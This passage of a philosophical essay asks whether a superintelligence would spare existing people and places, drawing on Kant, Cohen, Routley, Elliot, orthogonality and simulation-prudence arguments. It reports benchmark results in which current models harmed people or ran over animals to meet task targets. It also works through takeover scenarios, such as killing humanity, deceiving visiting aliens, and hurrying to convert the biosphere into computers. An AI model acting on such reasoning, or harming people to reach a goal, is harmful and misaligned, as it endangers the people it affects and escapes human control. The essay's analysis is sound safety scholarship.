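In Kant's argument for dignity, things with a price are valuable because someone wants or enjoys them, so anything that satisfies the same want can replace them. A person, however, can choose her own ends and ask whether everyone could act on the principle she is acting on. On a common reading, Kant thinks this capacity gives other things their worth, so its own worth can't depend on whether anybody wants it. A person therefore has no equivalent, and nobody may treat her merely as a means. Removing the villagers to make room for more interesting people treats them merely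 as a means.

The step about the source of worth is the weakest. A mint makes coins valuable without being a coin, and human choice might likewise give things value without having any special value itself. Many people who doubt the derivation still accept its conclusion because it fits convictions they are surer of than any theory, such as that a murderer can't make amends by having a child, however gifted the child is.

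Dignity makes better sense as a limit on what can justify killing someone than as infinite value. If "no equivalent" meant infinite value, five people would be worth no more than one, and a rescuer would have no reason to save five people over one, which is absurd. Understood as a limit, dignity rules out killing someone so that a more interesting person can take their place.

The replacement villagers would also have dignity, provided they can reason and choose. If someone discovered the swap a year later, removing the replacements would not correct the wrong. So dignity protects created persons as fully as those who already existed, though it gives no one a reason to create them.

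### Beings that can suffer, and the total view

Kant's account has trouble with infants, and it protects animals only indirectly, since he thought cruelty to them was wrong mainly because it leads us to treat people worse. Jeremy Bentham, writing in the same decade, thought the question to ask about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, whether or not anyone is curious about it, so anyone who could prevent it has some reason to. This applies to the villagers, their dogs and the birds in the marsh, and it would also apply to simulated people if they are conscious.

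But the swap was painless, so suffering gives us no reason to object to it. Someone who cares about good experiences as well as bad ones may even favour it. On a total view, the better outcome is the one with more well-being overall, no matter whose it is. Suppose each villager would have had 40 more units of well-being, and each newcomer will have 50. The swap then raises the total from 20,000 to 25,000.

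Peter Singer accepted this reasoning for some animals. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he argued that if an animal has no sense of its own future, creating another with an equally pleasant life can make up for killing it painlessly. He exempted self-aware beings because they want to go on living. In 1974, Robert Nozick described a "utility monster" that gets so much more well-being from every resource than anyone else that total well-being is highest when it gets everything. Nozick meant this as an objection to adding up well-being, but an engineer who could design minds might be able to build a utility monster.

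One reply is that the villagers lose something by the swap, while the newcomers would have lost nothing without it, because they would never have existed. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, illustrates this with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's children and wealth, and afterwards gives him ten more children and twice as many animals. The extra animals may well compensate Job for the ones he lost, but the new children, however lovable, do not make up for the dead ones. Nebel thinks Job has reason to regret that his family was replaced.

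If people who might never exist have no claims, as this reply holds, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to create someone whose life will be nothing but misery. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) discusses a related case, suggesting it would be difficult to deny that deliberately selecting embryos with disorders that cause severe retardation is a bad idea. Someone may agree simply because they believe such selection would harm the existing population, which is compatible with the reply. Their agreement counts against the reply only if they are considering more than the effects on people who will exist whatever we decide.

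One can also reply that the swap raises the total but is still impermissible. In a second case from Nebel, two strangers are drowning, and you can save both by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who will then drown. Two survivors seem at least as good an outcome as one, but most people think you may not take the lifebuoy. If killing one person to save two existing people is wrong, killing 500 to make room for 500 who don't yet exist is even harder to defend. A committed total utilitarian will answer that our reactions to both cases are mistaken. I think accepting this answer means giving up a very firm conviction for the sake of a simple theory, but no argument has settled the dispute.

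### Cohen's defence of existing value

Replacing a church doesn't require killing anyone, so if its loss matters apart from the people who use it, the reason has to be about valuable things in general. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. He gives three grounds for it: people can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, they can value it because of its special relation to them, and they should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

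The main reason is that we can value a particular thing itself, and not only the value in it. According to Cohen, someone who would exchange an old church for any slightly better building cares about the value in the church but not about the church, which she treats as a container for that value. To value the church itself is to want it to survive. Nebel compares this with love and quotes Yeats's line about loving a woman for herself alone and not for her yellow hair, since a man who would leave her for someone with yellower hair does not love her.

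Cohen's reason has limits. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing gets for being the particular thing it is, then replacement is justified only when

$$y - x > \Delta(x)$$

as Bader (2013), in his review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, puts it. Suppose the church is worth 100 and its extra weight is 20. A new church worth 115 would not justify demolition, and one worth 125 would. Cohen did not say how large the extra weight is. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour this truth when it conflicts with others.

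Bader, who is sympathetic to Cohen's aim, finds several problems with treating the bias as extra value. Once the new church is built, it too will be a particular existing thing with extra value. If that extra value counts in advance, it cancels the old church's advantage. If it doesn't, people should dread the replacement beforehand and may be glad of it afterwards. The right choice also depends, oddly, on the order of events. With the figures above, a council should reject the church worth 115 and accept the one worth 125. But if it wrongly builds the first, that church now counts for 135, so the council should keep it rather than replace it with the one worth 125.

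Bad things pose a worse problem for Cohen's bias in favor of what exists. If existing good things deserve extra loyalty, existing bad things would seem to deserve extra hostility. Suppose a bad institution is worth −10 but counts for −15 because it exists. Replacing it with one worth −12 looks like an improvement. Once the replacement exists, it counts for −17, so replacing it with one worth −14 looks like an improvement too. After ten such replacements, the institution is worth −30. Cohen could say that the bias applies only to good things, but Bader asks what would explain the difference.

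It also matters whether the extra weight is proportional to a thing's value or the same for every valuable thing. Suppose a fire threatens one cathedral worth 100 and ten chapels worth 9 each, and there is time to save only the cathedral or the chapels. If the extra weight is a fifth of a thing's value, saving the cathedral is better, by 120 to 108. If it is a fixed 5 for each thing, saving the chapels is better, by 140 to 105. A fixed extra weight would therefore protect a world full of small, ordinary things better than it would protect a few masterpieces.

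Bader concludes that Cohen would do better to say that existing things have a status people must respect, somewhat as persons do in Kant's ethics. Others keep the intuition but explain it differently. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants to maximise value can account for many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as one source of final value. The new church is then worth less than it seemed, because it lacks 800 years of baptisms and burials. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues that only one type of value gives a reason to conserve the things that have it, so there is no general conservative bias to defend.

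Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we become attached to things that are part of our lives, that severing an attachment hurts, and that this is a reason to prefer a thing somebody is attached to over one nobody is. This is plausible for a parish that loses its church, but the swap removed the parishioners along with the building, so no one was left to be hurt. If attachment is the whole explanation, a replacement that also removes everyone attached to the church does the church no wrong. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises problems for views based on existence and on attitudes, and suggests that a view based on what happens to the object itself can solve them. On that view, the loss of the church would matter even if everyone who loved it had gone.

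Patel spoke of what an AI could turn us into, and Cohen's principle applies less clearly to that than to outright replacement. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) concludes that the principle gives no general objection to enhancing human beings. It may even favour enhancements that preserve something valuable in them, such as a treatment that kept old people's memories intact. But an AI that altered the villagers until nothing they cared about remained would still be destroying valuable things.

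### The charge of status quo bias

An obvious objection to Cohen is that he may be treating a common error as a principle. People often prefer an option just because they already have it. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Among those with the more reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred to keep their less reliable service, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one. It is unlikely that the electricity company happened to give most customers in both groups the service that suited them.

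Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect this error in ethics. In their example, some critics think that a safe treatment to make people more intelligent would have bad effects overall. Bostrom and Ord would ask these critics about a treatment that made people slightly less intelligent. Nearly all would think that bad too, which commits them to the view that human intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small change either way makes things worse. Very few points on a long scale are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if we were at one. The critics therefore need to explain why we would be, and if they can't, bias is the likely reason for their view.

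There can be reasonable grounds for leaving a quantity as it is. Evolution may have already set it at its best level, as it probably has with the size of the heart relative to the body. The disruption of changing may outweigh the benefit, which is a reason for Americans to keep their miles and pounds. The change may also be too risky, or may not benefit people who already exist. Bostrom and Ord think none of these reasons justifies opposing higher intelligence, and they add a second test that accounts for all four at once.

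In the double reversal test, a chemical in the water supply is going to cause mild brain damage, so people take a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will end up more intelligent than they ever were. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. But then they must think higher intelligence is good overall, and it is hard to see why they should have refused the therapy if there had been no chemical.

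Under the first test, someone who objects to replacing the villagers with more interesting people should say what she thinks of replacing them with duller ones. She will object to that too, so she prefers the present village to a change in either direction. She can easily explain why it is better than both alternatives, because each begins by removing 500 people. Bostrom and Ord's test also covers only the overall consequences of a change, and they expressly set aside the possibility that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences.

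The church case is less clear. Nebel points out that if Cohen is right, a defender of the church can pass the test in the same way, since demolition destroys an existing thing of value whether the new church is better or worse. Cohen can also answer the double test. Suppose a flood had destroyed the old church and the parish had built a finer one. Nobody would demolish the finer church to rebuild the old one, and Cohen would agree that it should stay, because it is now the existing church. He could still consistently oppose demolishing the old church if there had been no flood.

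These answers assume the disputed principle, which may attract us only because we share the electricity customers' weakness. We can test this with cases where nothing of value is at stake. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, with no accidents, costs or confusion. Many people would see no reason to stay on the left. If the feeling behind Cohen's principle were only bias, they should feel some loyalty to the left too. But Nebel also reports an experiment in which people preferred whichever car colour the researchers had arbitrarily called the status quo. So bias does operate where there is nothing to cherish, and it probably strengthens our attachment to churches too. I would still count Cohen's reason, but give it less weight.

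His third ground, that some things should be accepted as given, can pass the test in another way. Bostrom and Ord note that Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because parents should be open to children they did not design, seems to think parents already control too much. He would welcome less control, so he can't be accused of favouring the present level just because it is the present one.

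### The last man

The marsh has no dignity in Kant's sense, and suppose that nobody is attached to it. Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, argues that destroying it would still matter, using the example of the last man alive after the collapse of the world. Before he dies, he sets out to destroy every living thing he can, animal or plant, and does so painlessly if that makes a difference. No one else is left to be harmed or to miss what he destroys.

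Routley argued against the view, which he thought typical of the West, that people may do as they like as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. On that view, the last man does nothing wrong, but most people feel sure that he acts wrongly. If they are right, something other than people has value that doesn't depend on people.

In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley argue against philosophers who would reply that value is by definition a matter of human interests. They say a definition can't settle this, because ordinary usage doesn't restrict words like "value" and "moral" to humans, and a definition that does so assumes a substantive claim without arguing for it.

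It is harder to tell what people are reacting to. Lamb's *The Last Man* examines what the example does and does not show. We may be condemning the man rather than the loss, since wanton destruction shows an ugly character whatever is destroyed. To test this, we can imagine an asteroid doing the same damage. If the loss seems just as bad, the man's character isn't the explanation. Or we may be thinking of the animals' future pleasures, which utilitarians could count. To rule that out, we can suppose that only plants are left. My own reaction is weaker in that case but does not disappear, and I doubt that everyone would still have one.

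Even if Routley is right, his case concerns destroying something without replacing it, so we can't use it to judge a last man who clears a forest to sow a richer one. The case can show that the marsh has final value, but the swap replaced it with a marsh that has more of whatever makes marshes interesting.

### Faked nature

In *Faking Nature* (1982), the Australian philosopher Robert Elliot considers mining companies that wanted to dig up wild land, such as coastal sand dunes, and promised to restore it so well that nothing of value would be lost. He asks what would follow if they could keep that promise.

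Elliot's argument depends on a comparison with art. Suppose someone promises you a painting by Vermeer but gives you an exact replica of one that no longer exists. You will be disappointed even though the two look the same, because you wanted a thing with a particular history. Elliot argues that people who value wilderness also value it partly for its history, because it has come down from the past without human interference. A restored dune lacks that history however closely it resembles the original, so it can't have the original's full value, although it is much better than a hole in the ground.

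Elliot's standard is therefore an exception to the argument that an AI could copy any found thing and then improve the copy, because even a very skilled AI cannot make a marsh that nobody made.

The strongest doubt is whether an origin that no one could detect can matter. Two marshes might be identical down to the last atom, with no record of which came first. Examining them wouldn't reveal which was the original, since an exact copy of an old tree would have the same rings. Both marshes could also do the same things for visitors and wildlife.

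Elliot replies with the case of a wilderness lover whom others deceive. They may give him the experience of wilderness through a machine, put him among plastic trees, or take him to land that was strip-mined and then restored so well that he can't tell. Elliot holds that he is cheated each time, even if he never finds out. That seems right about the man, who wanted one thing and got another. The case shows that undetectable facts can matter to someone who cares about them, but not that they would matter if he had never cared, and in the swap nobody who cares about them is left.

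The comparison with painting is also imperfect. A Vermeer is admirable partly because painting it was a difficult achievement, which the replica painter did not match, but the marsh is no one's achievement. So Elliot has to say that freedom from interference is itself valuable, at least in things that are valuable in other ways, since he doesn't claim that natural diseases are good. I find this believable but not compelling. His argument also doesn't protect the rest of the village, because people made the church, and by his standard the fields around it are already modified nature.

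### How much better a replacement would have to be

For each part of the village, it is possible to say roughly what gain would outweigh the reason to leave it alone.

| Reason | What it protects | Gain that would justify replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's dignity | Beings that can reason and choose | No gain in how interesting or happy their successors are |
| Claims against suffering | Beings that can suffer | On a total view, any net gain, if the killing is painless |
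| Cohen's existing value | Any valuable thing, including institutions and ways of life | More than the thing's extra weight, which Cohen leaves open |
| Routley's last man | Living things, against pointless destruction | Possibly any real gain |
| Elliot's natural origin | Wild nature | A gain in other values large enough to outweigh the lost history |

Most of these reasons were worked out for human choices, where the replacement is usually a little better or worse. A superintelligence might offer much larger gains. If the old church counts for 120, including its extra weight, and an AI could replace it with something worth 10,000, Cohen's inequality favours demolition by a wide margin.

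However, the AI could probably build its masterpiece somewhere else. Suppose it would be worth 9,990 on another site. Building in the churchyard then adds only 10 and destroys 100, so the church should stay even without any bias in its favour. The extra weight of 20 changes the answer only if the site itself adds between 100 and 120. Ordinary final value is therefore enough to protect most things where there is plenty of room, but a modest bias won't save what stands on a site the AI badly needs. Neither calculation would affect what an AI did unless it accepted that the church has final value.

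Dignity is the only one of these protections that doesn't weaken as the possible replacements improve, but it doesn't guarantee that existing people can keep all their resources. Suppose the AI builds new people elsewhere and their population grows to trillions. They have dignity too, and they need land and energy. Kant's principle forbids anyone to kill the villagers to make room for them, but it doesn't entitle 500 people to keep the whole valley.

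## Whether a superintelligence would act on those reasons

A superintelligence could understand Kant's argument for dignity better than any philosopher and still kill the villagers, if nothing it wanted depended on their dignity. The reasons for valuing what exists would protect people only if those reasons motivated the AI, or if it had some other reason to act as they require.

### The orthogonality thesis

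In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends, which a mind could use to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very stupid system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

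David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act supports the thesis. On his view, someone who believes that a village has final value will protect it only if she also wants to protect such things. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if some moral beliefs do move whoever holds them, an AI might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

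Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it. Bostrom therefore makes his claim about intelligence rather than rationality, which some philosophers take to include wanting the right things.

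In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run, and as physically possible machines. If so, intelligence alone won't make an AI kind. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and developers will build only a few of them. Bostrom himself suggests that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. A language model imitates human writing rather than copying a brain, so any motives it inherits probably resemble human ones less closely.

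### The hope that it would discover moral truth

Some people hope that a superintelligence would work out what is really valuable and come to want it. *What might superintelligences value?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, presents this idea as Kant's side of a dispute with Hume. On its reading of Kant, some things are worth wanting and others are not, so rational beings who learn more should end up wanting the same things.

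The post grants that a machine could be very good at getting what it wants without being rational in Kant's sense. But it argues that an AI could reliably look after people only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can thwart, or relationships that can go badly. Such an AI would be a rational agent. It would also want knowledge, whatever its other goals, and in trying to understand the universe it might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that changed what it wanted. Musk's AI would be a good candidate, since its mission is to understand the universe.

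A post from Oxford University Press warns that an AI built to be friendly could one day realise that people do not matter at all, and reluctantly set us aside for some higher purpose. We might then be worse off than if nobody had tried to make it friendly. The philosopher Tim Mulgan defends a worldview in which this could happen. His book *Purpose in the Universe* argues that there is a cosmic purpose and that human beings are irrelevant to it.

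A commenter on the post objected that it misdescribes Kant, because his principle is purely formal and does not direct anyone towards a particular end. If this is right, the warning doesn't apply to Kant's own ethics. An AI that accepted his principle could pursue many ends, but it could not kill the villagers to make room for more interesting ones. By contrast, if an AI were convinced of the total view, it would replace them with happier people and believe it was right to do so.

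The hope therefore requires that there be a moral truth, that the AI find it, that the AI be willing to act on it, and that acting on it protect the people who exist now. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. If each has a 50% chance, the total is about 6%.

An AI that discovered no moral truth and had no special interest in people could still spare them. It might care about them slightly, think it prudent to treat them well, or have a use for them.

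### A small degree of care

An AI that controlled the Sun's output would lose so little by leaving Earth its sunlight that even slight care for people would be reason enough to do it. The LessWrong essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* bases a forecast on this. It supposes that people would not want an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk. Training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt to give an AI good values, might lead it to care about us roughly that much.

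The essay predicts that the survivors would live rather well. A mature superintelligence would not need anything from humanity, so it would have no reason to treat us as farmers treat hens. It could also run our small share of the universe as well as physics allows. But people would lose any prospect of a larger share, which is the "permanent disempowerment" in the essay's title.

Whether an AI would spare humanity depends heavily on timing. Suppose it values humanity's survival at a millionth of everything else it could achieve. Once it controls the Sun, that is about 2,000 times what the sunlight reaching Earth is worth to it. But if sparing people in its early years, when it still needs land and power on Earth, meant giving up 1% of what it could achieve, the loss would be 10,000 times the most it would accept. One commenter on the essay raised this problem, suggesting that an AI in a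 hurry might convert the biosphere into computers. A reply conceded that an AI willing to give up very little could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

Another commenter brought up Yudkowsky's billionaire, who doesn't hand over $77 just because he can afford it, but admitted that billionaires do make some gifts. Jeff Bezos had the engines of Apollo 11's rocket raised from the seabed and gave them to the Smithsonian, though the public had no say in what it received. An AI might likewise decide that storing our brain scans was generous enough. The reply was that billionaires face more good causes than they could fund, while there is only one humanity and it would need only a modest share of an AI's resources. This is a fair answer if the AI cares about humanity at all, but Yudkowsky aimed his comparison at people who expect an AI to spare resources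 for us even if it doesn't care.

The creation argument also applies to care. An AI that cared slightly about human welfare, and set aside a millionth of its resources for it, could produce more welfare by designing new people who were easier to make happy. It would protect people now alive only if it cared about them in particular, much as Cohen's loyalty is to the existing church. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a superintelligence that lets things keep some autonomy because they already exist, even if they are not "the best possible thing to create". But it doesn't show that training would produce care for existing people rather than for welfare in general.

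A slight concern might also disappear. An AI normally has reason to keep its final goals, as the cube-maker did, but in one of the exceptions Bostrom lists, an AI may drop part of a goal if storing or processing it takes too much effort for how rarely it affects a decision. Concern for a single planet would affect very few of the decisions of an AI spread across a galaxy. The exception probably wouldn't matter much for a goal as simple as "leave Earth alone", which takes hardly any memory to store.

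A less driven AI would need less concern for people to leave them alone. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that "goal-directedness" is a vague term, and that training and economic pressure may not favour the kind that amounts to a zealous drive to control the universe. An AI that stopped when its results were good enough might never want the small share of sunlight that reaches Earth. Competition between AIs would make such restraint harder to keep up.

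### What present models do when harm helps with a task

Nobody can yet measure how much a superintelligence would care about people, but researchers have measured what present models will give up to avoid doing harm. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) put models in charge of farms, hospitals, banks and other organisations. In each scenario, the model could meet its target but harm some people, for example by injuring farm workers, or miss the target and harm nobody. The scenarios added pressures a manager might face, such as the threat of termination or competitors who already accepted the harm. In a control set, the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

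| Model | Chose not to harm people | Chose to damage objects to meet the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks the kindest, but it protected furniture almost as much as people, so it may have been avoiding damage of any kind. GPT-4o harmed people more often than not, yet it clearly distinguished them from objects, which it almost never spared. When asked directly which option did more harm, the models gave answers that matched human judgments. Like the agents Bostrom describes, several of them could identify what would hurt people and still chose it. Simhi and colleagues also found that a prompt stressing the goal's importance lowered some models' harm avoidance by ten points or more.

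In those scenarios the harm was part of the choice the model had to make, and avoiding it meant missing the target. The slight-concern argument is about victims who are in the way and easy to spare. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this, though with animals. Nine models each drove a pair of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200. The tank held enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without killing any animals.

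One version of the instructions told the models that the crew's score would depend partly on its morality, without defining the term or mentioning animals. The other version left morality out.

| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
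| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they were not killing animals by accident. Saving fuel doesn't explain much of the killing either. In about a fifth of cases, swerving would have used no extra fuel, and some models still drove over the animal. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most corn of any model while sparing nearly every animal. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig is a living creature when the instructions mentioned morality, but called it "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" when they did not.

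This is awkward for the slight-concern argument, because the models rarely spared animals unless something reminded them to, although sparing them always took little effort. Unrelated text also easily weakened the reminder's effect. Adding four lines about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3% to 18%. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) reports a similar failure with no reminder. When asked to make bookings, nine of ten frontier models picked options that were kind to animals less often than chance would, because the cruel option most closely matched the request.

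Extra reasoning made the models much better at acting on a moral concern in their instructions, but scarcely led them to look for one on their own. When the instructions mentioned morality, turning on Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning cut the share of animals it drove over from 94.3% to 4.5%. When the instructions didn't mention morality, the share fell only from 100% to 98.4%. GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern less sharply. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

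A model that flattens a simulated pig might never do the same to a person. Developers train models hard to avoid harming people, and human writing treats human lives as far more important than animal ones. Some models in the harvest game also remarked that it was a game. But the slight-concern argument relies on how an AI would treat beings much weaker than itself, and human writing on that subject is full of farming and hunting, so a model might have learned the wrong attitude from it. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* describes even humans as "far from reliably human-friendly".

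A superintelligence could be kinder than these models or much worse. Any concern it had would probably be steadier, because it might not forget what it cared about whenever someone gave it operating instructions. Adding a line about morality worked in the harvest game, but there may be no equivalent fix for a superintelligence. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow its instructions.

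### Prudence towards aliens and simulators

An AI that didn't care about people might still treat them well in case someone more powerful was watching. If it later met an alien civilisation, the aliens might not trust a machine that had killed its makers. Or it might be living in a simulation whose operators wanted to see how it behaved. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* considers the possibility of a "cosmic host" of very powerful beings, which could include a god.

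Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, addresses this argument to AIs themselves, hoping they will read it early in their development. He builds on Rolf Nelson's 2007 promise that if people ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate the rogue AIs that might have existed instead and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humanity. A real rogue AI could not be sure that it wasn't one of the simulated ones, so it would have a reason not to destroy humanity. Turchin acknowledges that a rogue AI may not believe that anyone will build a friendly AI, or that a friendly AI could simulate it.

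Turchin asks the AI to devote a millionth of its resources to humanity. An AI with a galaxy would give people the energy of about 100,000 stars. He estimates that the AI should put the chance that it is in a simulation above 50%, and perhaps above 99%. He also estimates that the atoms in human bodies are worth less than about one part in 100 billion to it. He concludes that giving up that millionth would raise the AI's chance of survival by more than a millionth.

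Whether that follows depends on what the simulators want and on how much success inside a simulation is worth to the AI. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is in a simulation, and *c* the share of its achievements that it gives up by sparing people. Let *s* be what it could achieve in a simulation as a share of what it could achieve in reality. Finally, let *d* be how much likelier the simulators are to keep it running if it spares people than if it kills them. Sparing them pays when

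$$d > c\left(1 + \frac{1-p}{p\,s}\right)$$

The first row below uses Turchin's 50% and his millionth. The other rows change one figure at a time.

| Chance of being in a simulation | Worth of success there, compared with reality | Share given up by sparing people | How much sparing people must improve the AI's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The same | One millionth | 2 in a million |
| 0.1% | The same | One millionth | 1 in 1,000 |
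| 50% | The same | 1% | 2 in 100 |
| 50% | A thousandth | One millionth | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | A billionth | One millionth | Impossible |

With Turchin's figures, the argument works even if the AI has only a tiny suspicion about the simulators. It also works if the chance of being in a simulation is much lower, but it can fail completely if the AI doesn't value what it does there. An AI that wanted real titanium cubes might regard simulated cubes as worthless. It would then act as if the world were real, because nothing it did in a simulation would matter to it.

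The simulators might instead be looking for a ruthless AI, in which case *d* would be negative and the AI should kill people to please them. Turchin answers that the two cases are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later, whereas killing them is irreversible. That gives the AI a good reason to wait while it loses little by waiting. But he also says that a young AI is the most dangerous kind, since people may try to stop it and competitors put it under pressure. Such an AI could lose everything by waiting.

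Aliens would be easier to fool than simulators. If they arrived in a million years, an AI that had kept our genomes and records could have killed everyone long before and raised a contented population for the visit. Deception could be harder if the AI did something Bostrom mentions, which is to rewrite its own final goals to win others' trust. It might, for example, make itself value keeping its promises for their own sake, and let others verify the change. If aliens insisted on seeing real concern for its makers, an AI that had been acting out of prudence might make itself care about them. If the aliens only wanted proof that it would deal honestly with them, it could provide that without keeping any people alive.

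### Whether people would be useful

People might also supply work or ideas that an AI wanted. This is likely early on, but it would protect people permanently only if there was something they could always do for a superintelligence using fewer resources than anything it could build would need.

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would find people useful. In chess, a person working with an AI plays better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. Doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone. Some people object that a variety of perspectives is always helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could get more variety by designing a range of AI minds, which would also use much less energy than people do. Their reply has the same form as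 the creation argument, but it concerns usefulness rather than interest.

Economists reply, more convincingly, that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. This argument from comparative advantage explains why a superintelligence would trade with people whose property it respected, but not why it would respect their property. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't operate. A superintelligence might likewise leave some jobs to people so that it could concentrate on others. Unlike the surgeon, though, it could also use the resources its workers live on to make more workers like itself. Suppose one person's work is worth 3 to an AI, and the land and energy that keep that person alive would be worth 10 if the AI used them for its own machines. The AI would gain more by trading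 with the person than by leaving them idle, but it would gain most by taking the land and energy.

Turchin mentions the artist George Widener, who makes complicated pictures out of digits that he believes only a future AI will be able to solve. Widener hopes AIs will want to keep people alive for the entertainment. But an AI that enjoyed such puzzles could presumably make better ones for itself, since it would know how hard it likes them to be.

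Even if people turned out to be useful, that would protect them only as far as they were useful. Yudkowsky and Soares write that happy, healthy, free people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. An employer that cared only about output would have no reason to keep anyone too young, too old or too ill to work, and no reason to let the others do anything but work. As with the hens, people would live well under a superintelligence only if it cared about them at least a little, and went on caring after it had no use for them.
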